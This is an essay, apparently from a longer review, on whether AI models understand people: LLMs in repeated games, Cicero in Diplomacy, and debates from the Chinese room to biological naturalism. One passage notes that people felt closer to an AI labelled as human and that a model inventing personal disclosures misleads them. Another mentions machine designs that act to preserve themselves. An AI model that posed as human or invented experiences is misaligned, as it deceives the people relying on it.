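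The game world is simple because its characters never resist. Liam goes wherever the player sends him and doesn't wonder why. The persuasion experiments involved real people who could argue back, but a persuader could do well by supplying information without thinking much about their beliefs. Slater's test requires planning around beliefs, but not handling replies. A con artist or a good teacher has to plan around what people believe while responding to what they say.

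### Two games

Economists use simple games to study situations where each person's best choice depends on what someone else does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
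| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She gets more by defecting either way, and the same is true for Ben. So if they play once and care only about their own payoffs, both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

Playing repeatedly changes this, because Ben can punish Ana tomorrow for what she does today. It also makes forgiveness valuable. Suppose they play ten rounds and Ben defects in the first by mistake. If Ana overlooks it and they both cooperate from then on, she ends up with 27. If she instead defects from the second round on and Ben does the same from the third, she gets 0, then 5, then 1 in each of the last eight rounds, for a total of 13.

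In the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game, Ana prefers a concert and Ben prefers a football match, but both would rather go together than alone.

| | Ben: concert | Ben: match |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: concert** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: match** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each person's best choice depends on what the other does. Ana should go to the match if Ben will be there and to the concert if he won't. If both toss a coin, they miss each other half the time and average 1.25 each. Most couples would work out without any mathematics that they can take turns choosing the event, which is fair to both and gives each an average of 2.5 over many weeks.

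Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated games of both kinds. GPT-4, released in 2023, did well in games that reward self-interest, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it kept defecting after the other player defected once. In the Battle of the Sexes, it failed to settle into taking turns. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) note in *Beyond Successful Play* that prompting a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own can improve its coordination. As in the Schelling-point game, models seem to have some relevant knowledge about the other player that they don't use unless told to.

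### Keeping track of an opponent

A player can win at such games without understanding the opponent. For example, a player can beat someone who always plays rock just by counting their past moves. Xie and colleagues tried to separate playing well from working out what an opponent expects.

The researchers used a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places and fifty rounds per match. The seeker gained a point for choosing the same place as the hider and lost one otherwise, and the hider's score was the reverse. The opponents were computer programs. The simplest followed fixed habits, while the more advanced ones estimated the other player's likely next move and, in some cases, what that player expected of them. Because they set the programs' rules in advance, the researchers knew exactly what each program predicted at every moment and could compare this with a model's report.

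When given the opponent's actual expectation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the best move 96 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent without it, although this rests on only 54 decisions. When it had to work out the expectation from earlier rounds, its estimates were less accurate than a fixed guess that the opponent always thought both places equally likely. So GPT-5.4 could use the information well but had trouble getting it, which is roughly the opposite of the usual complaint that models know things about people but fail to act on them.

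Requiring GPT-5.4 to write out a prediction before each move raised its score by 9 points per match when it was hiding, but made no clear difference when it was seeking. Xie and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then played much better against the most advanced of the six programs it had trained on, but improved little or got worse against some of the others. Its reports of what the opponent expected were still worse than the fixed guess.

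No people took part, so we don't know how the programs compare with a typical person. The best programs in this game are built to be unpredictable and to exploit predictable players. Many adults would probably lose to them, and few could say what move the program had predicted in a given round. But people rarely face such an opponent. They more often deal with someone like a landlord or a younger brother, whose motives they can guess from a lifetime of knowing similar people.

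### Bargaining and getting close

Negotiation combines the conflict of a game with the open-ended talk of persuasion. Suppose a student would sell her bicycle for at least £100 and a buyer would pay up to £160. Any price in between leaves both better off, but she wants a higher price and he wants a lower one. If she needs the bicycle until Friday and he doesn't mind waiting, a later handover might be worth £10 to her, and a good negotiator would find this out. A tester therefore has to decide whether to score the price, the combined benefit or the pair's willingness to deal with each other again, since a machine might do well on one and badly on another.

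The best-known test of a machine against people in this area involved Cicero, which Meta built for the board game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planning program. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Its opponents played Diplomacy as a hobby, so they were probably better at it than most adults. But Diplomacy has a fixed definition of winning, whereas one side in a divorce settlement may not know what it wants until the other offers it.

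Some relationships have no such object, and people talk simply to get to know each other. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that in emotionally engaging text conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human stranger, but only when the AI was labelled as human. As with expressions of sympathy, it matters whether people believe their partner is a person. People also usually become close by telling each other things that could embarrass them, such as the details of a divorce. A model that describes its own divorce has made it up and risks nothing, so a person who feels closer to it as a result has been misled and might resent finding out.

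### Groups, meetings and long relationships

Almost all these experiments involve two or three parties who type, and even in Diplomacy, players negotiate mostly in private pairs. At a family dinner with five people, by contrast, someone has to notice that the teenager has gone quiet, and changing the subject for her sake may annoy the uncle who was enjoying it. Machines have rarely been tested against a human baseline on the skills that hold a group together, such as sharing out attention or defending someone who is absent.

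Meetings in person are another gap in the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport, standing and physical presence may matter more in a courtroom than in a chat window. They also cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive listening over video added nothing. These results give some reason to doubt that human persuaders would match machines if people could see them. However, changing someone's view of a policy is only a small part of what people do in person, and a text experiment can't test whether a machine could calm an angry man face to face.

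The largest gap in this research is the lack of evidence about relationships that develop over time. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, which is long for this kind of study. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after months, but only to measure the remaining effects of one or a few conversations. Trust between people grows through repeated chances to let each other down. A friend who forgets your birthday may repair the damage by admitting it and remembering next year, and how she does it tells you something that ten pleasant evenings didn't. A machine can write a good apology, but whether it behaves differently months later depends partly on whether its makers have given it a memory.

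Reputation works over a similar period, as people tell each other how someone has treated them. A builder who cheats one customer in a small town may lose several future customers. But chatbot users mostly talk to the chatbot alone, and one user's bad experience does not automatically change how it treats another user or what that user expects from it.

A useful experiment would assign people a regular partner for six months, either a model or another person, and give them shared tasks in which each sometimes has a reason to let the other down. The researchers would introduce a few misunderstandings and see which pairs recovered. They would also need to find out what the participants' friends had heard about the partner. Such a study would be expensive, and the model might be withdrawn before it ended. Jones and Bergen couldn't even run their fifteen-minute games with GPT-4.5, because OpenAI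 had already withdrawn it.

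## Whether passing social tests amounts to understanding people

Social tests measure performance, which is what a person or machine does on a given occasion. Competence is the ability to do well across a range of cases, including unfamiliar ones. Understanding is harder to define, but in this debate it usually means knowing what the words and events are about. Someone who understands a family quarrel knows what one person feels wronged about and that the other may see it differently.

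Performance can be worse or better than competence. A tactful woman who hasn't slept may say something cruel. As an example of performance that is better than competence, the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Philosophers disagree about whether a system could also have competence without understanding, handling every quarrel well while knowing nothing about any of them.

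### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a machine could pass such tests without understanding comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle disputed the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands. A group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never says so.

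Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with a large supply of Chinese writing, a language he doesn't know. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He finds their shapes in an English rulebook, which tells him which symbols to pass back. The people outside think of these exchanges as questions and answers, and the rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

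1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 states the view Searle is attacking, which he calls strong AI. Premise 2 rests on the thought experiment. According to Searle, a program deals with symbols only by their shapes. It has a syntax (rules about which marks go with which), but nothing in those rules connects a mark to hamburgers or anger.

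Now suppose a woman pushes a note under the door saying that her brother hasn't spoken to her since she sold their late father's car without asking him. The man doesn't know that the note describes a quarrel, but he works through his rulebook and passes back a page of symbols. It advises her to apologise first for not asking, and then explain why she needed the money. She does, and her brother rings the next day.

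It seems clear that he understands nothing about her family. But the advice was real advice, and it worked. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, similarly argues that a program that writes music in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is any good. The thought experiment assumes that the answers are as good as a person's, so it can't show that a machine would give worse ones.

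### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. On their view, he is only one part of it, much like the processor in a computer. The quarrel makes this idea more plausible than it first sounds. To give good advice to any family, the rules would have to produce different answers depending on whether the brother knew about his sister's debts, and on whether she knew that he knew. Something in the room other than the man must therefore keep track of who knows what.

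Searle responds that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also objects that a stomach processes information at some level of description, so the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things, which nobody believes.

Some critics answer that the man's head would then hold two minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by David Cole, who imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be Searle's or reflect his memories or personality. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nothing there understands it. This seems right, and it leaves a gap in Searle's argument. But it doesn't show that there is a second mind,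 and Searle complains that his critics assume one.

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what its words mean. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected in the right way to the things and people they refer to. Searle answers that the man in the room would receive the camera's signals as more symbols. The man could steer the robot across a kitchen to comfort someone without knowing that there was a kitchen. Searle adds that supporters of this reply give up the claim that a program alone is enough for understanding.

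The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man following rules provides the wrong kind of connection to the world. Other kinds might still work. Searle allows that a machine could understand if it had the brain's causal powers, but that is a separate claim about what minds need to be made of.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Searle's argument is about every possible program, while Block describes one program that clearly has no intelligence. Block notes that people can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. In his example, a huge team of programmers lists every such conversation in which at least one side talks sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its next line. After each later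 remark, it does the same using the whole conversation so far.

Block imagines a machine that stores a reply for every conversation that could take place in an hour, so it would pass any conversational test of that length. If you told it that your brother had stopped speaking to you, it might reply with great tact, but only because a programmer had already thought of that exact conversation and written the answer. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

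If Block is right, whether something thinks depends partly on how it produces its answers. Aunt Bertha and the machine could give equally sensible answers to everything anyone might type, yet only she would be thinking. Block rules out only some ways of producing sensible answers, and he doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain. He imagines Martians who make films, write for our journals and turn out to have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

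Not everyone accepts this verdict. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that software, rather than programmers, could create the table by working out all of an intelligent program's answers in advance. It isn't obvious why storing the answers would destroy the intelligence. But even on McDermott's account, someone judging whether the table is intelligent has to look beyond the conversation to where its answers came from.

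### Why a trained network can't be such a table

Nobody could build Block's machine, but his argument requires only that it be logically possible. He supposes, arbitrarily, that there are a thousand trillion meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. The number of possible conversations is then a 1 followed by 1,500 zeros, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott allows longer remarks and estimates that the number of entries in the machine's table would have about 17,500 zeros.

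A network with a trillion parameters can't contain more than a minute fraction of a lookup table that lists a response to every possible input, so it must have methods that each cover many cases. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares a lookup table to a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, which can't tell you what 13 × 12 is. Similarly, a stored list of quarrels couldn't produce a sensible response to a quarrel nobody has described before, so a language model that does this isn't just using such a list.

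However, a model could be partly a table. Block suggests a hybrid with a small number of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's. A model that recognises the outline of a false-belief story and gives the usual answer would be using one such trick.

Training can take a network beyond memorisation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised the answers, then learned a general method, and finally lost the parts that had stored the answers. But clock arithmetic has one exact rule, and there may be no comparable rule to learn about jealousy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the view that models are like Block's machine as the default hypothesis, and concludes that rejecting it depends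 on studying how models learn and what happens inside them.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

As a model reads a story, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for information about a character's beliefs. They might write a thousand stories in which Mia moves Tom's keys, and have Tom see her do it in half of them. They then train a probe, a very simple program, to tell from the activations alone whether Tom's belief about where the keys are is true. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information that correlates with whether his belief is true.

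This doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also have found something other than belief, such as the phrase "while he was out", which is more common in stories where Tom misses the move. Careful researchers therefore use the same phrases in both kinds of story, and they alter the activations to see whether the model's answers change. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues reported that probes could read the beliefs of different characters from a model's activations, and that altering these activations changed its performance on theory-of-mind questions.

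In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of whether language models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, the kind people use to understand hints, irony and other non-literal speech. In people, the two seem to rely partly on the same brain regions. If the same machinery also serves both in language models, this would suggest that the models have something like a general model of minds instead of a separate trick for each kind of test.

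Tsvilodub and colleagues first tested 48 openly available models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Models that did well on theory of mind tended to do well on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language ability did. But a model that reasons better in general would do better on both, so the researchers also examined the internal workings of 20 of the models, from the Qwen-2.5, Llama, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2 families.

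The researchers gave each model pairs of contrasting stories. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In another, a printed bus timetable is out of date because the route has changed. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a false belief. The researchers found the units, or individual positions in the activations, that differed most between the two kinds of story. They set these units to zero, up to 1 per cent of the total, and tested the model again. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units that differed little.

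Switching off the selected units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the comparison units did. Switching off the selected units did not reliably lower scores on general language tests. But the data didn't clearly support the researchers' prediction that it would harm pragmatics more than general language.

Switching off the selected units reduced theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the study's statistical scale, only 0.06 more than switching off the comparison units did. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from switching off units at all. The stories about what speakers intend, which should be closest to pragmatics, didn't produce the predicted pattern either.

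Switching off the selected units had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as a story goes on. The mechanisms that theory of mind and pragmatics share may therefore keep track of things in general, including beliefs, so the results aren't evidence that part of the model is devoted to minds. General tracking would still be useful for understanding people, since working out where Tom thinks his keys are requires remembering where he left them.

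Switching off parts of a model is a crude method, because a part can be necessary for an ability without producing it. Removing a radio's fuse silences it, for example, even though the fuse doesn't pick up the signal. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems fair. They tested none of the leading commercial models, and nobody knows whether those would give clearer results.

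Better experiments of this kind could show that a model doesn't work like Block's table, but they couldn't persuade Searle that it understands, because he holds that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. He would presumably say the same about a unit that stands for Tom's belief.

### Using your own mind as a model

A different argument against machines starts from how people understand one another. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward in 1986, we use our own minds as models of other people's. To predict how a friend will take losing a promotion, you imagine losing it yourself, notice how you react, and expect her to react the same way. You can do this without a theory of disappointment, just as an engineer can use a wind tunnel to find out how a wing behaves without calculating it.

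The rival view, called theory-theory, holds that we rely on a large body of knowledge about minds, much of it unspoken. We know, for example, that people usually try to get what they want, and that someone who feels slighted may go quiet. We predict what the friend will do by applying such generalisations to what we know about her.

A critic of machines could use simulation theory to argue as follows:

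1. Understanding people means using your own mind as a model of theirs.
2. Machines have no minds to use as models.
3. So machines can only theorise about people and cannot understand them.

There is some evidence that people do simulate. Birch and Bloom found a bias in adults that we would expect if people used their own minds as a model and failed to set aside what they knew.

Other evidence suggests that people don't understand each other through simulation alone. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level. People whom Milgram had asked beforehand expected almost nobody to go that far. If they had accurately simulated the situation, many should have found that they would obey too. Defenders of simulation reply that imagining the experiment at a desk is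 very different from having a man in a lab coat tell you to continue. Many researchers now think that people combine the two methods.

Even if people always simulated, premise 1 would still depend on the claim that theorising can't amount to understanding, which seems false. A doctor who has never had a panic attack may know from hundreds of patients that it feels like dying, that reassurance can sound like dismissal, and that the fear of another attack can keep someone at home for months. We would normally say that she understands her patients, perhaps better than someone who has had one mild attack.

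Premise 2 depends on what counts as a mind. If a mind requires feelings, machines probably don't have one. But simulation might only require something that responds to an imagined situation roughly as a person would. A language model can write what the disappointed friend might say next and use that to predict what she will do. This has the structure of simulation, even if the model feels no disappointment. So the argument doesn't show that machines can only theorise, but it does identify something that people can do and current machines probably can't, which is to find out how a situation feels by imagining it.

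### Competence without comprehension

Searle says that he understands English fully, French less well and German even less, but that a computer's understanding is zero. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected this sharp line. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that nature is full of competence without comprehension. Termites build elaborate mounds, although no termite has a plan of the mound or knows what it is for. On Dennett's view, comprehension comes in degrees and develops out of many competences working together, rather than being an extra ingredient that some competent systems have and others lack.

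We already think of children's understanding as developing gradually. A four-year-old who says that her parents are getting divorced may know only that her father is moving out. At eight she may worry about which of them will be lonely at Christmas, and at thirty she may see why they stayed together as long as they did.

If Dennett is right, we can measure understanding by how many different things a system can do with what it knows. By that measure, GPT-5 understood a character in SimpleToM less well than its best score suggests, because it usually identified what she believed but often failed to use this when judging her behaviour. Searle would object that this measures only competence, and that a system could be fully competent while understanding nothing. Dennett's view makes the child easier to describe, but it won't persuade anyone who finds it obvious that neither the man in the room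 nor anything else in it understands anything.

### Which objections predict mistakes

Searle's argument gives no reason to expect machines to make social mistakes, and neither does Block's if his lookup table is complete. If Searle is right, a program could give better advice about quarrels than any living adult without understanding any of it. That lack of understanding might matter a lot to someone who wants her adviser to know what she is going through.

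If models are *partly* lookup tables, they should do well on common situations and poorly on rare ones that look similar. They made this kind of mistake when Adu could see that his flower had moved. A model relying on stored patterns may also offer the usual sympathy to a woman whose mother has died, even after she has said that her mother was cruel and she feels mostly relief.

The argument from simulation predicts that machines and people will make different mistakes. If machines depend on generalisations from text, they should do worse than people in situations that few have written about but most can easily imagine. To judge how long a colleague will stay patient in a hot room with a broken fan and a speaker who keeps losing his place, you can imagine sitting there, while a model may have little relevant text to draw on. But people should do worse than machines when their own reactions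 mislead them, as Milgram's results suggest they sometimes do.

The results on entity tracking also suggest a test. If models use the same machinery to follow objects and beliefs, they should struggle with long stories that involve many moves, whether or not the stories include people. Researchers could write each story twice, once with a character whose belief goes out of date and once with a label or timetable that goes out of date. A model that fails equally on both versions probably has trouble keeping track of changes, while one that fails only on the version with a person has trouble reasoning about minds.

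## Whether brains and computers differ in kind or only in material

Searle argued that a machine could think only if it had causal powers like the brain's, which raises the question of what a mind has to be made of. A nurse's brain is made of living cells, while a language model runs on silicon chips. This difference may matter no more to comforting a patient than wood or steel matters to a crutch, but some philosophers and neuroscientists think it matters a great deal.

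### Two meanings of computation

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. The device has a finite set of symbols and a finite set of rules, such as "in state 3, if you see a 1, write a 0 and move left". Computation in Turing's sense is anything such a device can do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, notes that the computers behind today's AI are universal Turing machines, which can carry out any such computation if they have enough storage.

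Turing also proved that some problems are beyond any such device. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, so this limit on computers doesn't necessarily give brains an advantage.

Under the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's broad definition, a mechanism computes if its job is to transform something according to a rule that depends only on differences within that thing, not on its material. An abacus computes because its rules concern the positions of the beads, which could be wood or glass. Digital computation uses separate symbols, while analogue computation uses quantities that vary continuously, like the lengths on a slide rule. Piccinini thinks neurons do something that is neither purely digital nor purely analogue. A neuron either fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, or doesn't, but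 the timing and rate of its spikes vary continuously.

By this definition, a brain may compute without being a Turing machine, or it may not compute at all. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) separates the strong view that the mind is a computational system from the weak view that scientists should describe it in computational terms. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that a good computational model of a brain doesn't show that the brain is itself a computer. Meteorologists, for example, compute the path of a storm without assuming that the storm is a computer.

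### What a difference in kind would be

Brains and computers differ in speed and efficiency. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip used to run large language models can use several hundred. Better engineering can reduce such differences, but a difference in kind would remain however fast, large and precise computers became.

Brains and computers could differ in kind in two ways. The brain might do something that no program can do, in which case machines would always fail at some task. Or a program might do everything the brain does and still lack something the brain has, such as conscious experience. A creature is conscious in this sense if it feels like something to be that creature.

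Seth points out that simulating something produces the real thing only if computation alone can produce it. A simulated stomach doesn't digest food, but a simulated calculator that adds 7 and 5 really does add them. Comforting someone is like addition if we ask whether the person calmed down, and may be like digestion if we ask whether the comforter felt anything.

### Functionalism and multiple realizability

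Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Embarrassment, for example, typically comes from realising that others have seen you make a mistake, and it makes you blush, want to leave and avoid the subject afterwards. For a functionalist, any state that plays this whole role, including its effects on other mental states, is embarrassment. Computational functionalists add that the relevant roles are computational, so a computer running the right program would have the same states.

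The main support for functionalism comes from multiple realizability, the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in different physical materials. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hilary Putnam was the first to argue for it, in 1967. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If pain is a particular kind of brain state, every creature in pain has that kind of brain state.
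2. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in pain, but their brains are too different for them to share one kind of brain state.
3. So pain is not a particular kind of brain state.

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different physical states can produce the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* calls the argument based on this thesis the most influential one against identifying mental states with brain states. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences other than physics. People can pay a debt with coins, a cheque or a bank transfer, which have almost nothing physical in common, yet economists can discover laws about payment. Fodor thought psychologists could likewise discover laws about minds without tying them to one material.

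Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that Putnam describes pain in broad terms but brains in fine detail. If we describe both broadly, an octopus and a person may share a kind of brain state as well as a kind of pain, but if we describe both in detail, they may share neither.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Jaegwon Kim argued that supporters of the thesis must either deny that mental kinds are genuine properties with effects of their own or identify them with physical kinds. He compared mental kinds to jade, a name that covers two different minerals, so what a geologist learns from samples of one may be false of the other. "Understanding a friend" might be like this if people and machines do it in very different ways. A psychologist could then learn a lot about one but predict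 little about the other.

All the animals in Putnam's argument have neurons. Seth adds that a state that can occur in several materials can't necessarily occur in every material. So even if Putnam is right, his argument only makes a silicon mind more plausible, and defenders of the idea need a further argument to extend his conclusion from molluscs to computers.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

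Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to supply this with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Then they replace another, and continue until your whole brain is silicon. At each stage the parts affect one another in the same pattern as before, which Chalmers calls having the same functional organisation. You therefore behave as you always did. His argument about your experience is this:

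1. Suppose the final silicon brain has no experience, although its functional organisation is the same as yours.
2. Then, somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes all at once or fades gradually.
3. It is very unlikely to vanish all at once, because replacing a single neuron would then wipe out a whole field of experience.
4. If it fades gradually, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and fully rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences.
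5. Such a person is very unlikely to exist.
6. So the silicon brain probably does have experience.

Chalmers calls the person in premise 4 Joe. At a basketball game, Joe admires the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only a tepid pink and feels only the mildest twinge. People do sometimes make mistakes this large about their own experience. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but Chalmers argues that they no longer reason normally about their condition, whereas Joe reasons as well as you do.

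In Searle's version of the case, you realise that you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere for this horror to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when you were enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

In a second version of the argument, replacing a tenth of your brain with a chip would make you see blue where you now see red. Surgeons install the chip beside the original tissue and flick a switch back and forth between the two. Your experience would then alternate between red and blue, but you would never notice, because everything you think and say would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

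Seth reports Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on neurons, then Joe's experience would change, and he might not notice. This objection seems partly fair. We trust people's judgements about their own experience because in every case we know of, such as falling asleep, experience and brain function change together. All of those cases involve living neurons, so they are weak evidence about someone who is half silicon. A difficulty with Block's reply is that it implies a healthy, attentive person could be wrong about whether he is in agony.

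Premise 1 also assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers says that if it couldn't, there would be no silicon duplicate, and his principle would still hold because it covers only systems with the same functional organisation. But then the principle doesn't settle whether silicon minds are possible. Mogensen likewise points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with the laws of nature ruling out every conscious system without neurons and similar cells.

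Chalmers's thought experiment also shows little about social ability. If perfect replacement chips existed, the silicon nurse would calm her patients as well as before, because he stipulates that her behaviour doesn't change. Philosophers who think the material matters have concentrated on whether such chips could exist, which is a question about neurons.

### Causal powers and chemistry

Searle thought that brains cause minds roughly as leaves cause photosynthesis. A computer can model every molecule involved in photosynthesis without making any sugar. Something with a different chemistry might be able to do what a leaf does, and Searle thought that only experiments could show whether something other than neurons can produce a mind.

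The trouble with Searle's view is that he never said which of the brain's powers are the important ones. Presumably some, such as warming the skull, are not. Searle found it absurd that a set of water pipes arranged like a brain could be conscious. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd for a mass of neurons to be conscious, yet brains are.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao starts from functionalism itself and gives a more detailed reason to doubt that silicon could replace neurons. She argues that the more jobs a part does, the fewer materials can do all of them. Almost anything heavy can serve as a doorstop, but a neuron does an enormous number of jobs, many of them chemical.

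One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes through cell membranes instead of travelling along a fixed connection, so a replacement chip would have to detect it at a vast number of places. Another signalling molecule, ATP, is also the cell's main supply of energy. Astrocytes, which biologists long regarded as only support cells, release signals too, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

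A functionalist can reply that the chips need only copy the effects of these molecules. In a simulation of the whole brain, nitric oxide would be a set of numbers, so no chip would have to detect a gas. Cao answers that the calculation could be impossible in practice, since simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes enormous computing power. This is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain, but it doesn't show that a machine must copy one to deal well with people, and Cao doesn't claim that it does. Her doubts are mainly about the whole collection of states that make up a mind. She is agnostic or even optimistic about specific abilities in restricted conditions, because they depend on far fewer of the brain's functions.

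### Biological naturalism

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues partly from what living things do to stay alive and partly from the relation between a brain and its activity.

In a computer, engineers separate software from hardware. A programmer can write a calendar app without knowing anything about transistors, because the app's behavior doesn't depend on which electron went where. Seth thinks brains may have no such clean separation. One study he cites found that some of a neuron's spikes may help protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, the messages a neuron receives can't fully explain when it fires. Researchers have begun to develop measures of how well a system's large-scale activity can be predicted without knowing the small-scale details, so this part of the dispute may be testable.

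Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make a similar case, which they call biological computationalism. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026), Milinkovic writes that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate", and he gives biological computation three properties. It is hybrid, since discrete events such as spikes occur within continuously changing voltages and chemical gradients, and each affects the other. It is scale-inseparable, meaning that activity in molecules, cells and whole networks is so closely connected that changing one level changes the computation. It is metabolically grounded, because limits on energy shape what the brain can represent and how it learns.

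*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accepts that a material other than living tissue could support a mind if it reproduced the brain's style of computation. Its argument is about ordinary digital computers, so the difference it describes is one of organisation more than of material.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they haven't yet shown why these features should be part of what consciousness is, since they may only be how evolution happened to build it. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner raises a related worry that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Ordinary chips are also less cleanly digital than the contrast suggests. *Conventional Silicon as an Unconventional Computing Substrate* (2026) points out that they are noisy and lose energy as heat. Their voltages vary continuously,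 and engineers have to work hard to make them behave as if they had only two values.

The evidence for these differences between brains and computers is fairly good, but the claim that only things that work like brains have minds needs a separate argument. Birds fly by flapping, and for a long time everything else that flew under its own power flapped too, but that was a poor reason to think flight required flapping.

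### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a related distinction in 2022. Developers can copy a trained language model's parameters onto thousands of machines, and each copy will work the same way, so the model survives if one machine burns out. Hinton calls this immortal computation. A network trained on a cheap analogue chip could learn to exploit the slight differences between that chip's components and those of other chips, but its parameters would be useless on any other chip. Hinton calls this computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

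*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) develops the idea into a design for machines whose software and hardware are tied together from the start and which act to preserve themselves.

Seth uses the distinction between mortal and immortal computation to argue against conscious AI. Immortal computation takes energy because it requires continual error correction to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. He argues that brains are too efficient to be using that much energy, so any computations they do are probably mortal. If consciousness depends on those computations, a program that can move freely from one machine to another can't be conscious.

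But computation on silicon can be mortal too, so the distinction between mortal and immortal computation isn't the same as the one between cells and silicon. Seth himself describes experiments from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips. Some configurations relied on how close a component was to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried optimising his chips in fridges.

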